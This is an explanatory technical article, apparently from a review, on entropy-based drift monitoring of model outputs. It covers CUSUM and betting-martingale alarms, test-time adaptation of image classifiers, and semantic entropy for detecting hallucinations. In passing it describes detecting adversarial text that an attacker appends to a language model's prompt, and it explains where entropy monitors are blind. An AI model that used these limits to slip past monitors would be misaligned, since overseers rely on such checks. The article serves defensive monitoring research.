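# Entropy-based anomaly detection in streams of model outputs: what drift measures can and cannot distinguish

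## What entropy measures and how a change in it raises an alarm

Entropy-based anomaly detection monitors a machine-learning system by measuring how spread out its output probabilities are. A language model or an image classifier computes a probability for every possible output, and entropy summarizes those probabilities in one number, which is low when a single output has nearly all the probability and high when many outputs share it. Engineers record entropy over time and compare it with a baseline, a sample of normal behaviour. Drift is a change in the distribution of the monitored quantity relative to that baseline, whatever its cause.

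Researchers have proposed entropy monitoring to detect faults as different as wrong answers to factual questions, text that an attacker has appended to a prompt, and a provider's unannounced replacement of one model with another. The method is appealing partly because it needs no correct answers to compare against, and often no access to the model beyond figures that it already returns. But a rise or fall in entropy alone can't show which of these faults occurred, or whether any did, because entropy can also change when users start to ask harder questions.

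### Spread and distance

Take a model that answers a question with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The surprise of an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability, which with natural logarithms comes to 0.36 for A, 1.61 for B and 2.30 for C. Entropy is the average surprise, with each answer weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σ p log p = 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.80

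The unit is the nat. With base-2 logarithms, the same entropy would be 1.16 bits. Entropy is zero when one answer has probability 1. For three answers, its maximum is log 3, or 1.10 nats, when each has probability one third.

If A and C swap probabilities, entropy stays at 0.80 nats because the sum contains the same terms in a different order, but the model now usually answers C instead of A. If A is correct, accuracy on this question falls from 70% to 10%. No entropy threshold can detect this change, because the formula ignores which answer each probability belongs to.

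A different quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, does respond to the swap. For a current distribution P and a baseline distribution Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q)

or the average extra surprise of an observer who expects Q while the outputs come from P. Answer A contributes 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7) = −0.19, B contributes nothing, and C contributes 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1) = 1.36, for a total of 1.17 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. (In general it depends on which distribution comes first; in a plain swap like this one it happens not to.)

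Entropy therefore measures spread, and the divergence measures distance from a baseline. Whenever entropy changes, the divergence is above zero, but the divergence can also be large when entropy has not changed. However, computing the divergence requires the whole baseline distribution, with outcomes that match one by one, and the result is infinite if an output appears to which the baseline gave no probability. This is manageable for three fixed answers but awkward for free text, where two replies rarely match word for word. Entropy needs only one number per case, which an engineer can compare across questions that have no answers in common.

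Neither measure depends on which answer is correct. If C had been the right answer, the same swap would have raised accuracy from 10% to 70%, and the divergence would still have been 1.17 nats.

### The probabilities inside a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 131,000 entries in some current models. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1, called the next-token distribution. The software then samples a token (draws one at random according to these probabilities), appends it to the text and repeats the process.

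Operators can flatten or sharpen the distribution before the draw with a setting called temperature. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula, in which a token with logit z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T) at temperature T. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. For the three answers above, a temperature of 0.5 turns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.35 nats. A temperature of 2 gives 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, with an entropy of 1.02 nats. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) states the general rule that temperatures above 1 raise the entropy of the sampling distribution and temperatures below 1 lower it.

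So changing the temperature can more than halve the entropy of the outputs without any change to the model. How this affects a monitor depends on whether it reads token probabilities or counts sampled answers. Some model APIs, which are interfaces for other programs, return log probabilities, or logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* that the OpenAI API and the inference software vLLM typically compute these from the raw logits, as if the temperature were 1, regardless of the user's setting. A monitor that reads these logprobs therefore measures the same spread at a given position at any temperature. Temperature still affects it indirectly, because a different token sampled early in a reply leads to different text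 afterwards. A monitor that counts sampled answers is exposed to the full effect of temperature.

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at one position, and it does not depend on which token the software draws. The surprise of the drawn token, which is its negative log probability, does. At a position with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, token entropy is 0.80 nats, while the surprise is 0.36, 1.61 or 2.30 nats, depending on the token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over a text. A text in which every token had a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token had been drawn from four equally likely options.

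When a model samples text at temperature 1, the average surprise and the average token entropy agree over the long run, because entropy is by definition the expected surprise. The two can differ in text that someone else wrote, such as a user's prompt. If the model puts nearly all its probability on two or three continuations and the next token is not one of them, entropy is low and surprise is high at the same position. A detector that uses perplexity and one that uses token entropy can therefore give different results for the same prompt.

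### Computed entropy and counted entropy

Calculating token entropy exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Anyone who runs the model has these probabilities, but API customers get a few of them at best. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return log probabilities (logprobs) on request, with between 5 and 20 per token. Access also varies by type of model. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* includes a logprobs field in the response format but refers readers to a separate guide for the parameters that its reasoning models do not support.

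If only the K most likely tokens are available, one can add up −p log p over them and leave out the rest. Moslonka and colleagues measured the leftover probability on 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open-weight model, and found a median below 0.0001 at K = 10. They also derive an upper bound on the missing entropy by assuming that the leftover probability is spread evenly over the other tokens that the software may draw. If the software draws only from the 50 most likely tokens, a leftover of 0.0001 means that at most about 0.001 nats are missing, which is negligible. But if the ten most likely tokens cover only 90% of the probability, up to 0.60 nats can be missing. The approximation is therefore worst where the distribution is widest, at the positions a high-entropy alarm is meant to find.

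When no logprobs are available, the remaining option is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count the answers. If ten runs give A seven times, B twice and C once, the observed shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy formula applied to them gives 0.80 nats. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate. If researchers first group answers that share a meaning, the same calculation gives a form of semantic entropy.

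The plug-in estimate tends to be too low because rare answers often don't appear. An answer with a probability of 0.1 is absent from ten runs about 35% of the time. If the counts are eight As and two Bs, the estimate is 0.50 nats although the model has not changed. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed the shortfall for semantic entropy on five models. In place of the unknown true value, they used an estimate from 100 samples and the models' own probabilities. Their correction borrows from ecology, where the number of species seen exactly once in a survey indicates how many were missed. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with many acceptable answers, the correction cut the mean squared error of a ten-sample estimate from between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model, to between 0.69 and 0.83, which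 is still sizeable.

Entropy estimates improve slowly as the number of samples grows. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) estimated the entropy of whole responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples, and the estimate was still rising at 64. Long responses have far more possible versions than any practical number of samples can cover.

This bias matters less for drift detection than for measurement if the number of samples stays fixed, because the baseline is then too low as well. An engineer who takes five samples per question for the baseline and twenty in operation will record a rise in entropy caused entirely by the larger sample. An entropy estimate from ten samples also cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats, so increases beyond that point do not show up.

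### Three kinds of stream

"Entropy over time" can refer to at least three sequences of numbers, and an alarm means something different in each.

When the stream consists of the tokens within one text, each token position supplies an entropy value, the sequence lasts for a single prompt or reply, and an alarm refers to a passage in that text. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) compute token entropy along a user's message to find where text appended by an attacker begins.

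The monitor can send the same input repeatedly and record how the outputs are distributed each time. Chauvin and colleagues track an API with the one-letter prompt "x" and record the logprobs of the reply's first token. Because the input never changes, users cannot cause drift in this stream, so any change must come from the model or from the software and hardware that run it. However, a single prompt tests very little of what the model does.

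A stream can be built from responses across all traffic, with each reply supplying one value, such as its average token entropy, which Moslonka and colleagues call the entropy production rate. This stream covers everything users ask, so it also shifts whenever their questions change.

Traffic-wide entropy is also ambiguous in a way that the other two streams are not. It can mean the average of the individual responses' entropies or the entropy of all the outputs pooled together. If a model answers half of its questions "yes" with certainty and the other half "no" with certainty, the average entropy is zero, but the pooled entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the mix of questions then shifts until 90% call for "yes", the pooled entropy falls to 0.33 nats even though the model's behaviour on each question is unchanged.

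### From a stream to an alarm

An alarm rule starts from the baseline, which gives a typical value and a typical amount of variation. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use the median of the baseline entropies as the typical value. They measure variation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the baseline values from their own median, and multiply it by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. A few odd baseline values hardly change a median. The baseline comes from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every user's message. This assumes that ordinary user messages have about the same entropy as the operator's instructions, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues report observing.

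Some variation remains even when the input never changes. Chauvin and colleagues recorded the logprobs that GPT-4.1 returned for their one-letter prompt over two weeks in August 2025, and the values fluctuated around an average. Other users' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic slightly, and successive requests may go to different machines. If any difference from the baseline raised an alarm, there would be alarms constantly.

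Each new value H_t then becomes a standardised deviation:

Z_t = (H_t − baseline value) / baseline variation

With a baseline value of 0.80 nats and a variation of 0.10, an entropy of 0.92 gives Z = 1.2. The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single Z exceeds a limit such as 3. It responds to large jumps and lets a small, lasting rise pass. One remedy is a fixed window: average the last few values and compare the average with a limit. Another is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which statisticians developed in the 1950s and factories use to monitor production. It keeps a running total

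W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + Z_t − k)

that starts at zero, and it raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. The constant k, the slack, is subtracted at every step, so ordinary fluctuation drains away and the total returns to zero. Only a run of values that lie above k on average makes it climb.

The table applies the rule, with k = 0.5 and h = 3, to two short streams that share their first three values. Entropy then rises slightly and stays up in one stream, while in the other it jumps once and falls back.

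| t | Lasting rise: H | Z | W | Single spike: H | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.78 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.77 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.77 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.12 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.76 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.82 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 1.3 | **3.5: alarm** | 0.79 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

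During the lasting rise, Z never comes near 3, but W crosses the threshold at the eighth value. The spike would have triggered the single-value rule at once, but it raises W only to 2.7, and W then falls. However, a single spike with Z of 3.5 or more would have triggered the CUSUM, and so would a second spike of 3.2 at the eighth value, by bringing W to 3.8.

The running total also gives an estimate of when the change began. W was last zero at the third value, so the estimated onset is the fourth, which is correct here. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use the same rule to locate the start of an attacker's text. This total detects only rises in entropy. Detecting a fall requires a second total with the sign of Z reversed.

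A window of four values with a limit of 1.0 would have done slightly better on these streams, with an alarm at the seventh value for the rise and none for the spike. But the right window length depends on how long the change lasts, which nobody knows in advance. A much longer window dilutes a short episode, and a window of one value is the same as the single-value rule. The CUSUM has no window length, but k must still be chosen, and it sets the size of change to which the CUSUM is most sensitive. The usual value is half the shift that one wants to detect quickly, in units of the baseline variation.

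*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, tabulates the average number of values each rule processes before raising an alarm. Smaller numbers are better except in the row for no shift, where every alarm is false and larger numbers are better.

| True shift, in standard deviations | Single values, limit of 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
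| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-value rule, and it gives fewer false alarms. The single-value rule is slightly quicker for a shift of three standard deviations, and according to the chapter, practitioners often run both together.

These figures assume independent, normally distributed measurements with a known mean and standard deviation. Token entropies don't fit these assumptions well, because they cannot fall below zero and neighbouring positions in a text influence one another. The textbook's figure of 465 values between false alarms therefore does not carry over to a language model. Instead of taking h from such a table, Alshaalan and Rodrigues choose the threshold that performs best on labelled examples of attacks and harmless prompts.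 In their main experiments they also set k to 0, which removes the steady reduction in W, so W can drift upwards on harmless text if the text is long enough. This may be acceptable for prompts of limited length, but on a stream that runs for months, false alarms would be frequent unless h were very high.

### Measures of error

An alarm rule can flag normal cases or miss faulty ones, and several standard measures describe how well it performs. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Prevalence is the share of all cases in which the fault or attack is present, and when it is low, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate is small. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random faulty case above a random normal one, and chance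 level is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of faulty cases that raise an alarm.

AUROC requires no threshold and does not depend on prevalence. Precision and F1 depend on both, so an F1 score from a test set where half the prompts are attacks does not apply to traffic where attacks are rare.

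## Image classifiers: betting on whether prediction entropy has changed

Alshaalan and Rodrigues needed labelled attacks to choose their CUSUM threshold. Another family of alarm rules sets its threshold directly from the false-alarm probability an operator will accept. These rules treat monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vladimir Vovk and colleagues argued that such a rule should run alongside prediction algorithms and signal when they need retraining. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) applied the idea to the entropy of image classifiers' predictions, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend or criticise its design.

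A classifier trained on clean photographs becomes less accurate when the camera ages or the light changes. Test-time adaptation adjusts some of the classifier's parameters during use, using the classifier's own outputs instead of correct labels. Protected Online Entropy Matching (POEM), a method by Bar and colleagues, uses entropy both to detect that the images have changed and to decide how to adjust the classifier. An operator could also run the detector alone.

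### The bet, step by step

The detector needs a baseline of images similar to the training data, but not their labels.

1. Run the original classifier on the baseline images and record the entropy of each prediction. These values give an estimate of the cumulative distribution F, where F(z) is the share of baseline entropies at or below z.
2. When a new image arrives, compute the entropy Z of its prediction and convert it to u = F(Z), which lies between 0 and 1.
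3. Multiply the stake, which starts at 1, by 1 + e(u − 0.5), where e is the size and direction of the bet.
4. Raise an alarm if the stake has reached 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm.
5. Choose the next e from the values of u so far, and return to step 2.

A u of 0.9 means the new entropy is higher than about 90% of the baseline. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its mean is 0.5. The multiplier in step 3 then averages exactly 1 for any e, which makes the bet fair. If entropy has risen, u tends to exceed 0.5, and betting with a positive e makes money. If entropy has fallen, betting with a negative e makes money.

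Suppose e = 1 and u is 0.9 for every image. Each image then multiplies the stake by 1.4, so the stake is 14.8 after eight images and 20.7 after nine. The threshold for α = 0.05 is 20, so the ninth image triggers the alarm.

The value of e must depend only on past data. If it could depend on the current u, one could always bet on the winning side, and the stake would grow by 25% per image on average even if nothing had changed. After each image, Bar and colleagues use a gradient descent step to move e towards the value that would have earned more. They keep e between −2 and 2 so the stake can't become negative. On unchanged images e stays close to zero, so little money is at risk.

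### What Ville's inequality guarantees

A test martingale is a process like this stake: it starts at 1, never falls below zero, and has an expected next value equal to its current value if the null hypothesis (here, that nothing has changed) is true. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, states that under the null hypothesis

P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, imagine many gamblers who play this fair game and leave the table once they hold 20. Their average holding stays at 1. Nobody can hold less than zero, so if more than one in twenty left with 20, the average would exceed 1.

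An engineer can check the stake after every image, for as long as the system runs, and the probability of one or more false alarms over the whole stream is still at most 5%. Repeating an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every image does not give this guarantee, and a CUSUM on an endless stream of normal values will eventually raise a false alarm.

Ville's inequality does not guarantee that the detector will catch a real change, or that it will do so quickly. A gambler who keeps e = 1 on unchanged data typically loses about 4% of the stake per image. After 200 such images the stake is around 0.0001, and if u then jumps to 0.9, the alarm takes about 36 images instead of nine. Using an adaptive e makes the losses before a change much smaller, but late changes can still take longer to detect. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and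 Xia, 2026) proves an upper bound on the delay for a closely related test, and this bound grows roughly with the square root of the length of the normal period.

The guarantee also assumes that F is known exactly, but in practice it is estimated from a finite sample. With 100 baseline images, the mean of u on ordinary images will typically be off by about 0.03 from sampling error alone, which is enough for the best fixed bet to pass 20 after about 600 ordinary images. That number grows in proportion to the size of the baseline. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Bar and colleagues held out a quarter of the 50,000 validation images as a baseline. The same calculation gives about 75,000 images, more than the 37,500 that remained for their tests. An operator with a small baseline and a stream that runs for months would face a much higher risk of a false alarm.

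*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of its four authors with the earlier POEM paper, introduces a test that allows for this estimation error. The test compares every new value with a fixed baseline. Many older betting tests add each new value to the baseline, so after a change the abnormal values become part of what counts as normal. But the allowance for error makes the new test conservative when the baseline is small.

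Kuang and Xia found a way to avoid that allowance. A baseline of n values divides the number line into n + 1 slots. If N new values have already landed in a slot, the probability that the t-th new value lands there is (1 + N)/(n + t) under the null hypothesis. This probability rises with N because a slot that has received many values probably holds more of the distribution than the baseline suggested. Betting against these exact probabilities restores Ville's guarantee for a baseline of any size, though only on average over possible baselines.

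Kuang and Xia tested this on the softmax entropy of a small image classifier, ResNet-20, using images that other researchers had corrupted with noise, blur and similar effects. With a baseline of only 20 clean images, their test detected the change in 80% of trials within 28 corrupted images. With a baseline of 50, it needed 20 corrupted images. The test of Shaer and colleagues needed 94 corrupted images with the baseline of 50, and did not reach 80% within 5,000 with the baseline of 20. The corruptions were severe and Kuang and Xia ran the comparison themselves, but the results are direct evidence that a stream of entropies can reveal damaged images quickly.

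A small baseline still limits how reliably any such test can detect a change. For normally distributed scores, Kuang and Xia derive an upper limit on the detection probability of every test whose false-alarm guarantee covers all possible distributions. With 20 baseline values and a shift of half a standard deviation, the limit is about 72%, even on an endless stream, because longer monitoring adds information about the new distribution but not the old one.

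The test also requires that past values of u not help to predict the next one. Successive frames of a video violate this condition because a run of easy frames lets e settle on the winning side. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much such dependence can matter in a different setting, a model that forecasts a time series 96 steps ahead. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so their errors are strongly related. In a simulation with no change, a betting test with α = 0.05 raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the targets were independent, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when they overlapped.

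### Changes that the bet misses or misreads

The bet in step 3 makes money in the long run only if the mean of u differs from 0.5. Suppose that a change makes the classifier much surer of half the images and much less sure of the rest, so that u is 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. With e = 1 the multipliers are 0.6 and 1.4, so one image of each kind together shrink the stake by 16%. The gambler loses money faster than on unchanged data, even though the distribution of entropy has changed substantially.

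To fix this, Kuang and Xia bet on how far u is from 0.5. If the multiplier is 1 + e(|2u − 1| − 0.5) and e = 1, both values of u in this example multiply the stake by 1.3, and the alarm comes after 12 images (ignoring their small-sample correction). Nobody knows in advance which bet will be needed, so they also split the initial money equally between this bet and the bet on the mean, which delays the alarm here to the fifteenth image. In their simulations with 1,000 baseline values, bets on the mean almost never detected changes that only widened a distribution or made its tails heavier, while the distance bet and the split detected nearly all of them within 1,000 observations. Software is beginning to offer a similar choice. *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, from the documentation of the Python library MAPIE, describes one betting method that reacts mainly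 to one-sided departures and another that responds to more kinds but needs a warm-up period.

A better bet does not help if the entropies themselves stay the same. Bar and colleagues assume covariate shift, in which the images change but the correct label for each stays as it was: a blurred dog is still a dog. Under concept shift the correct label changes instead. If a hospital revises its criteria for calling a scan abnormal, an unadapted classifier gives the same probabilities for the same scans as before. The distribution of u remains uniform and the stake does not grow, although some answers that were right are now wrong. The POEM alarm therefore does not test for concept shift. (Other betting tests do try to tell the two apart, among them that of Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*.)

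The alarm can also go off when the classifier is working as well as ever on each class. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the mix of classes could trigger it and cause unnecessary adaptation. If cats are harder for the classifier than cars and the share of cats doubles, average entropy rises even though cats and cars look the same as before.

Even when the alarm is right, the size of the stake is a poor measure of the harm. The stake measures how certain it is that the distribution has changed, and on a long stream even a small change becomes very certain. In one experiment, Bar and colleagues changed the brightness of the images by the mildest of five levels, and the stake of an unadapted classifier reached about 10^200. On unchanged images it stayed below 1. Over a stream of 37,500 images, a mean u of 0.55 instead of 0.50 would be enough for a stake that large.

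### Why minimising entropy can collapse a classifier

Before POEM, the leading adaptation methods minimised entropy. TENT, the best known, adjusts the classifier after each batch of images to make its predictions more confident. The reasoning is that confident predictions are more often correct, which is true on average for a classifier that works. But a classifier can also reach zero entropy, the lowest possible, by answering "dog" with certainty for every image.

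A small example shows how adaptation gets there. A classifier gives three images probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 of being class A rather than class B, and all three predictions are correct. Adaptation can change one shared parameter, which moves all three towards A or all three towards B. In terms of an image's logit z = log(p/(1 − p)), the slope of its entropy is

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

so minimisation pushes each image further in the direction in which it already leans. The two A images pull the shared parameter towards A with a combined force of 0.44, while the B image pulls back with 0.18. As the parameter moves, average entropy falls steadily from 0.54 nats, and by the time it has reached 0.44 the third image stands at 0.5. From then on all three pull the same way. Entropy continues towards zero, and accuracy has dropped from three out of three to two out of three.

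Real networks have many more parameters, but later studies describe the same outcome. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies two shortcuts that reduce entropy without improving predictions. One is to align all logits with a dominant class, as in the example. The other is to inflate the logits, which, like lowering the temperature, raises confidence without changing any answer. According to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), collapse is more likely if the classifier wrongly favours some classes before adaptation begins. *RDumb* (2023) reproduced the collapse in a linear model with two classes, in which accuracy improved before it collapsed, so a short trial can give a misleadingly good impression.

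Researchers have kept the objective but added safeguards. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) excludes images with high-entropy predictions, which are often wrong, and steers the parameters towards regions where changing them slightly has little effect on entropy. An earlier method, SAR, restores the original classifier when average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

### Matching the old distribution instead

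POEM aims for the entropy distribution of the baseline instead of the lowest entropy. The current bet indicates how far the new entropies have moved, and the method uses it to calculate a corrected value

u′ = ½eu² + (1 − e/2)u.

With e = 1 and u = 0.9, u′ is 0.855. The method looks up the baseline entropy at that percentile and adjusts the classifier's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, to move the image's entropy towards that value. When e is zero, u′ equals u and the classifier does not change. A classifier that is certain of everything would no longer be optimal, because its entropies would be far below the baseline.

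Bar and colleagues first compared the two objectives on artificial data, with two classes of numbers centred on −1 and +1. Entropy minimisation moved the decision boundary until the classifier labelled every input −1, even when the test data had the same distribution as the training data. Matching left the boundary almost where it was. When they shifted all the numbers by 1, matching moved the boundary with them and restored the original accuracy.

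The main experiments use ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 types of corruption. The table gives accuracy in percent at the highest severity for two classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) and the older ResNet50. EATA, like SAR, adds safeguards to entropy minimisation.

| Method | ViT, all 15 types | ResNet50, all 15 types | ResNet50, snow | ResNet50, fog | ResNet50, elastic distortion |
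|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 51.7 | 31.4 | 40.3 | 34.0 | 18.6 |
| TENT | 62.2 | 25.5 | 22.4 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| SAR | 64.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| EATA | 64.1 | 38.6 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 28.2 |
| POEM | 67.4 | 38.9 | 21.6 | 35.6 | 9.1 |

POEM did best on all 15 corruptions with the ViT. On clean images, it barely changed either classifier's accuracy and did not make either one overconfident. TENT, by contrast, increased the ResNet50's calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) from 0.024 to 0.089.

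The ResNet50 results are much less favourable. The average gain over no adaptation is 7.5 percentage points, but POEM roughly halved accuracy on snow and elastic distortion and lowered it by about four points on frost. Most of the average gain also depended on two additions to entropy matching, which skip high-entropy images and give more weight to low-entropy ones. When Bar and colleagues removed these additions, the ResNet50 gained only one point, while the ViT still gained nine points, down from sixteen.

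### Restored entropy and restored accuracy

When Bar and colleagues let POEM adapt to the brightness change, the stake levelled off. They read this as successful adaptation, since the new entropies had become statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. They were right about the entropies, but a classifier that swapped "cat" and "dog" throughout would also match the baseline perfectly, because swapping answers doesn't change entropy.

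Adapting towards the old entropies can lower accuracy, as it did on snow and elastic distortion. Whether entropy had fully returned to the baseline in those runs is unclear, because Bar and colleagues plot the adapted distribution only for unchanged images and the mild brightness change. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) object more generally in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* that the entropy changes POEM detects "may or may not lead to a degradation in performance".

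Using one stream of entropies for both purposes is also somewhat circular, because adaptation works to remove the signal on which the alarm depends. Han and colleagues name POEM as an example of this design. In their forecasting experiments, the adapted model absorbed a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors showed little sign of the change, while those of an unadapted copy stayed high. Even so, under realistic delays in feedback, the adapted model was less accurate than the unadapted one in 29 of 30 comparisons. Their monitor used forecast errors rather than entropy, so the figures do not transfer to image classifiers, but the same remedy applies, which is to run the detector on a frozen copy of the classifier. The alarm then keeps indicating that the images differ from the baseline, regardless of adaptation.

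Schirmer and colleagues take up the separate question of whether the adapted classifier is still accurate, and try to answer it without labels for the new images. They measure how often the classifier's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus its highest class probability, exceeds a limit, then subtract the share of baseline images on which the classifier was equally uncertain but correct. The result is a lower bound on the error rate. Their method raises an alarm when this bound, with a margin for sampling error, exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests for a rise in expected error rather than a change in entropy.

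Schirmer and colleagues tested their monitor on a collapsed classifier by running TENT with a learning rate so high that the classifier soon assigned every image to the same class. The monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards, although its only information about the new images came from the failed classifier. It probably did so because it keeps 1,000 labelled baseline images and uses them to reset its uncertainty limit as the classifier changes. A collapsed classifier misclassifies nearly all of these images, so the limit drops until almost every prediction counts as suspect.

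The bound is valid only if the share of uncertain but correct answers grows from the baseline by no more than the share of confident errors on the new images. This condition held in nearly all of their experiments. For methods that adapt only the last layer of a classifier, however, the uncertainty-based bound became so loose that the alarm failed under severe corruption, and they had to replace uncertainty with a measure of an image's distance from typical members of each class. Checking the condition on a new stream requires labels for that stream.

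## Hallucination: when sampled answers disagree, and when they agree on an error

Unlike an image classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels, a language model can word one answer in dozens of ways, and entropy over exact wordings counts each as a different answer. This makes it harder to detect hallucinations (fluent, plausible but false statements) with entropy, because a model may put nearly all its probability on one fact and still spread it over many phrasings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) grouped answers by meaning before calculating entropy, and called the result semantic entropy.

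### Grouping answers by meaning

For each question, the procedure is as follows.

1. Sample ten answers at temperature 1.
2. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group. If each of the two implies the other, given the question, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculate the entropy over the groups.

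A second language model, GPT-3.5 in the original work, checks whether two answers imply each other, and only answers that do go into the same group. "Born in Lyon" implies "born in France" but not the reverse, so these two answers go into different groups. Whether one answer implies another also depends on the question. "Paris" on its own implies nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

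In step 3, each group's share of the ten answers can stand in for its probability, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this counted version performed about as well. Suppose a model answers a question about a date ten times, with 1912 five times, 1913 three times and 1915 twice. Semantic entropy is then

0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03 nats.

If ten sampled answers all give the year 1912 in ten different wordings, entropy over wordings is 2.30 nats, but semantic entropy, which is computed over meanings, is 0. Semantic entropy would still be 0 if the correct year were 1913 and all ten answers were wrong.

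### The 2024 results and later tests

The original test covered six open-weight models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and five question sets on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and arithmetic. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the reference passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. For each question they also sampled one answer at a temperature of 0.1, graded it, and checked whether semantic entropy was higher when that answer was wrong.

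Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy over wordings reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal state, with labels for right and wrong answers, scored 0.687. It did worse on question sets it had not been trained on. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

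Longer texts must first be split into claims, since two sampled biographies of the same person may differ only because one covers family and the other career. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and, for each claim, generated questions that it would answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question and averaged the semantic entropy over a claim's questions. This average separated false claims from true ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

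The models in those tests are now several generations old, and later results vary widely. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. AUROC ranged from 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) reported lower scores. Across eight question sets, the counted version scored between 0.56 and 0.80 on Llama 3 8B and between 0.55 and 0.68 on GPT-4o-mini. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.72 and 0.58 respectively.

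Villani and colleagues were comparing semantic entropy with their own method, and they used different prompts and models from Phillips and colleagues, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the models. Neither study included a frontier model from 2026. All these figures describe how well entropy ranks individual answers, not how well it estimates a model's average accuracy over its traffic.

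### Which errors count as confabulations

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. Confabulations are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model given the same prompt asking for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

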